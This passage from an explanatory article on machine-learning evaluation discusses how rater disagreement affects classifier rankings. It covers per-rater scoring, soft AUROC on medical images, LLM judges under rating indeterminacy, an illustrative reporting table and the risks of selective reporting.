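The large numbers in brackets are a poor guide for real benchmarks. A budget of 1,000 votes at 120 per item covers only eight comments, and 500 votes at 500 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because B is noisy in the same way on every item. Real classifiers fail on particular kinds of input, which a test of eight comments would mostly miss. The simulation also estimates the machines' distributions from K sampled answers, so a larger K improves the estimates for machines as well as humans. A classifier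 with a softmax outputs its probabilities directly. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't cover this case, and that they haven't checked the results by collecting new data.

Even in the simulation, collecting many votes per comment can have little benefit. With 2,500 votes in total and 20% noise on the toxic comments, A ranked ahead of B on Manhattan distance 86% of the time with one vote per comment and 87% of the time with 250 votes on each of ten comments. On accuracy, A ranked ahead 86% of the time with one vote per comment but only 23% with 250, partly because ties are common with so few comments.

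Other studies of human ratings also disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues report in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that collecting up to 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible on the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating each document once gives more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. The choice of score probably explains much of the conflict.

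For this comparison, it seems best to collect one random vote on most items and 20 or more on a random subset. All the items can then be used to estimate the difference in cross-entropy, and the subset can be used to estimate the entropy floor and to split the results by annotator agreement.

### One rater at a time

When items have several votes, most researchers combine the votes into a majority label before scoring. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that researchers should usually score the classifier against each rater separately and average the scores.

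The main example compares two classifiers, one that always answers "positive" and one that always answers "negative". On 35% of the items, 90% of raters say "positive", and on the other 65% of items, 30% do. The first classifier's expected agreement with a randomly chosen rater is 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the second's is 0.49.

Now replace the single rater with the majority of three. If the chance of a "positive" vote is p, the chance of a positive majority is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This turns 0.9 into 0.972 and 0.3 into 0.216:

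| Reference | Positive labels on the 35% | Positive labels on the 65% | Always "positive" | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| Majority of an unlimited panel | 1 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.650 |

The order reverses with three raters, and a larger panel makes the reversal worse. Voting exaggerates the lead of the more popular answer on every item. "Negative" leads on more items but by a smaller margin, so it benefits more when voting discards the margins.

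Averaging a classifier's score over individual raters gives random-annotator accuracy if the score is agreement, and cross-entropy against the votes if the score is log loss. Resnick and colleagues prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier serves a random member of the population. Serving a random member is the right goal when people legitimately differ, and a reasonable one when a correct answer exists but a mistake on an obvious item does more harm than one on a borderline item. If a committee of three will decide each case, though, the classifier should predict the committee's majority vote.

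The argument is weaker when there is one correct answer and all mistakes are equally harmful. The best reference is then the correct answers, but Resnick and colleagues show that if nobody has them, no panel size is guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly. In one of their examples, the classifiers agree with the truth on 74% and 64% of items. Measured against the majority vote of three raters, the worse classifier scores higher, 63.31% to 63.14%. Measured against a single rater, the better one scores higher, but only by 61.52% to 61.44%, a gap far too small to detect on an ordinary test set.

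Agreement with a single rater also badly understates how good an accurate classifier is. Suppose raters mislabel 20% of the truly positive items and 30% of the truly negative ones. A classifier that is right 99% of the time then agrees with a single rater on only 74% of items, and with the majority of five raters on 88%. Resnick and colleagues consider such settings uncommon, but medical images without a biopsy result, or photographs without a verified label, can easily be examples.

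They also propose rater equivalence, which makes a cross-entropy easier to interpret. It is the smallest number of raters whose combined votes predict another rater's vote better than the classifier does. The number depends on the method of combining votes. Raw vote shares from a few people contain too many zeros to be good forecasts, so using them makes the classifier look equivalent to more people than it is. Their algorithm instead calculates the probability of the next vote given the votes so far, which they prove is the best forecast under cross-entropy.

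### Clinical rankings

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, tested whether how labels are treated changes classifier rankings on medical images. They trained simple classifiers on features from four standard image networks for nine yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung. Their main metric was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In their soft version of AUROC, an image that six of ten experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative.

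Ordinary and soft AUROC often put different networks first. The squared correlation between them across the four networks ranged from 0.98 for pulmonary fibrosis to 0.47 for collapsed lung, both in the VinDr chest X-ray dataset. With only four networks, a single one can change this correlation a lot. The result was clearer in a separate test of methods for finding mistakes in image datasets, where one method for finding label errors ranked second on average precision, another ranking score, but near the bottom on its soft version. The same method came first on both versions.

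AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling cannot change it in a two-class task. These reversals therefore come from the labels and not from overconfidence.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists supplied the majority label for each finding, and the researchers scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. The table compares the average radiologist with Gemini 3 on whether an X-ray shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker:

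| Votes of the five | X-rays | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

On the X-rays with 3–2 votes, the model was close to the radiologists on accuracy and ahead of them on F1, but on the unanimous ones it was 26 points behind them on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 also appeared better than Gemini 3 on the most disputed X-rays and worse on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a dataset with a lot of disagreement can make a weak system look as good as an expert.

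Some of their examples are less solid. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 was 0.02 below the radiologists' overall but 0.35 below on the X-rays where five radiologists agreed. Only about six of those 162 X-rays were positive, so a few errors can account for the gap. The difference in accuracy was just 7 points. Selecting these X-rays also favours radiologists, because a sixth will probably agree with the other five.

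Disputed items are of little use for comparing how well classifiers match the majority label, but very useful for comparing how well they predict the full vote distribution. For example, when votes split 60–40, predictions of 0.60 and 0.99 for the majority label have the same accuracy but very different cross-entropies against the votes.

### When a rater would accept two answers

Votes can also leave out information that no score can recover. Companies now often use a language model to rate the outputs of other AI systems, and choose this judge by how well it agrees with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may find two ratings reasonable but have to pick one.

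Suppose raters split 50–50 on whether a comment is toxic. Half of them may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all of them may think either answer is defensible and pick one at random. The votes are identical, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know that in the second case every rater would accept "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the full set of acceptable answers from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several apply.

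One study compared nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse on later tasks than judges chosen using the sets of acceptable answers. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh by agreement with forced choices.

The researchers had only people's forced choices, however, not the full sets of answers they would accept, so they assumed various probabilities that a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The 31% is therefore a loss that could occur under plausible assumptions, not a measured one.

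Among the scores that use forced choices, the KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's led to the best selections. It ranks judges in the same order as cross-entropy against the votes. This divergence performed close to the ideal method until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3, while scores based on a single label did worse even at small values. This supports using cross-entropy when only forced choices are available. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to improve the question by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or letting raters mark every acceptable answer. For existing data, they found that asking for both kinds of answer on 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

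### A reporting table

The table below reports an invented comparison of two methods, E and F, on 2,000 two-class items. Each item has 21 votes. Ten votes determine whether the item is clear (1,600 items) or disputed (400 items), and the other 11 are used for scoring. The temperatures are fitted on another 1,000 items with one random vote each.

| Line | Method E | Method F | E minus F, with paired 95% interval | Decision it informs |
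|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Plurality of 11 votes | Same | – | Whether the accuracy is relevant to the use at all |
| Votes per item | 10 to sort, 11 to score | Same | – | How far to trust the labels, the floor and the split |
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 90.6% | +1.6 points (0.2 to 3.0) | Which method to use if only the top-1 class matters |
| Cross-entropy (floor about 0.15) | 0.328 | 0.256 | +0.072 (0.046 to 0.098) | Which method to use if people will act on the probabilities as they are |
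| Cross-entropy after recalibration | 0.245 | 0.241 | +0.004 (−0.004 to 0.012) | Whether to change the method or just fit a temperature |
| Accuracy, clear / disputed items | 97.0% / 73.0% | 96.5% / 67.0% | +0.5 / +6.0 points | Whether the extra errors are on items where people agree |
| Cross-entropy, clear / disputed items | 0.11 / 1.20 | 0.13 / 0.76 | −0.02 / +0.44 | Which items to send to a person |
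| Clipping rule | None, computed from logits | Same | – | Whether an arbitrary cut-off could have decided the ranking |

E is more accurate, so it suits a photo library, while F has the lower cross-entropy, so it suits someone who needs probabilities and can't recalibrate. But temperature scaling nearly eliminates F's advantage in cross-entropy and doesn't change either classifier's accuracy. Anyone with a few votes to spare for calibration can therefore use E for both purposes.

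On disputed items, E's raw cross-entropy is 1.20, well above the 0.693 for a 50–50 prediction, so it is badly overconfident there. Most of its lead in accuracy also comes from these items, where a different panel might have chosen other labels. A user who cares only about clear mistakes gains just half a point from E.

Paired intervals use the fact that both methods classified the same items. To calculate one, we take the difference between the two scores on each item, draw 2,000 items at random with replacement, average their differences, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the averages. In this example, E alone is right on 112 items and F alone on 80. If the accuracies had come from two separate test sets, the interval would be about −0.1 to 3.3 points, and E's lead could be due to chance. These intervals account for the choice of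 items but not for random variation in training, so a comparison of training methods also needs several runs of each.

If a dataset has verified labels, accuracy against them is worth reporting separately. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend listing the number of items and the share of positives in each agreement group, which would have revealed the six positive X-rays. Lionetti and colleagues, like Lefort and colleagues, ask dataset makers to release the individual votes. With the votes and each method's predicted probabilities, readers can calculate any result that the researchers left out.

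### Selective reporting

A table with so many scores gives researchers more chances to find one that favours their method. They could truthfully present E as the better classifier by reporting only accuracy in the abstract, or F by reporting only cross-entropy. If two methods were equally good and a researcher tested them on five independent scores at the 5% level, at least one difference would look significant 23% of the time. Real scores are correlated, which lowers this figure, but trying different reference labels, clipping rules and agreement groups raises it.

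Researchers should name the main score before seeing any test results, along with its reference label, the rule for clipping probabilities and the data used for recalibration. They should choose the score based on how people will use the predictions. Other scores can help explain the main result but cannot replace it. If some users of a public benchmark need only the top-1 class and others need probabilities, its organisers can name one main score for each group and publish two rankings.

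Naming a score in advance helps less when researchers have already seen how similar methods perform on the same benchmark, because they can predict which score will favour their own method. Reporting only one score wouldn't solve that problem, and it would hide the reversal in ranking from readers who need the other score.
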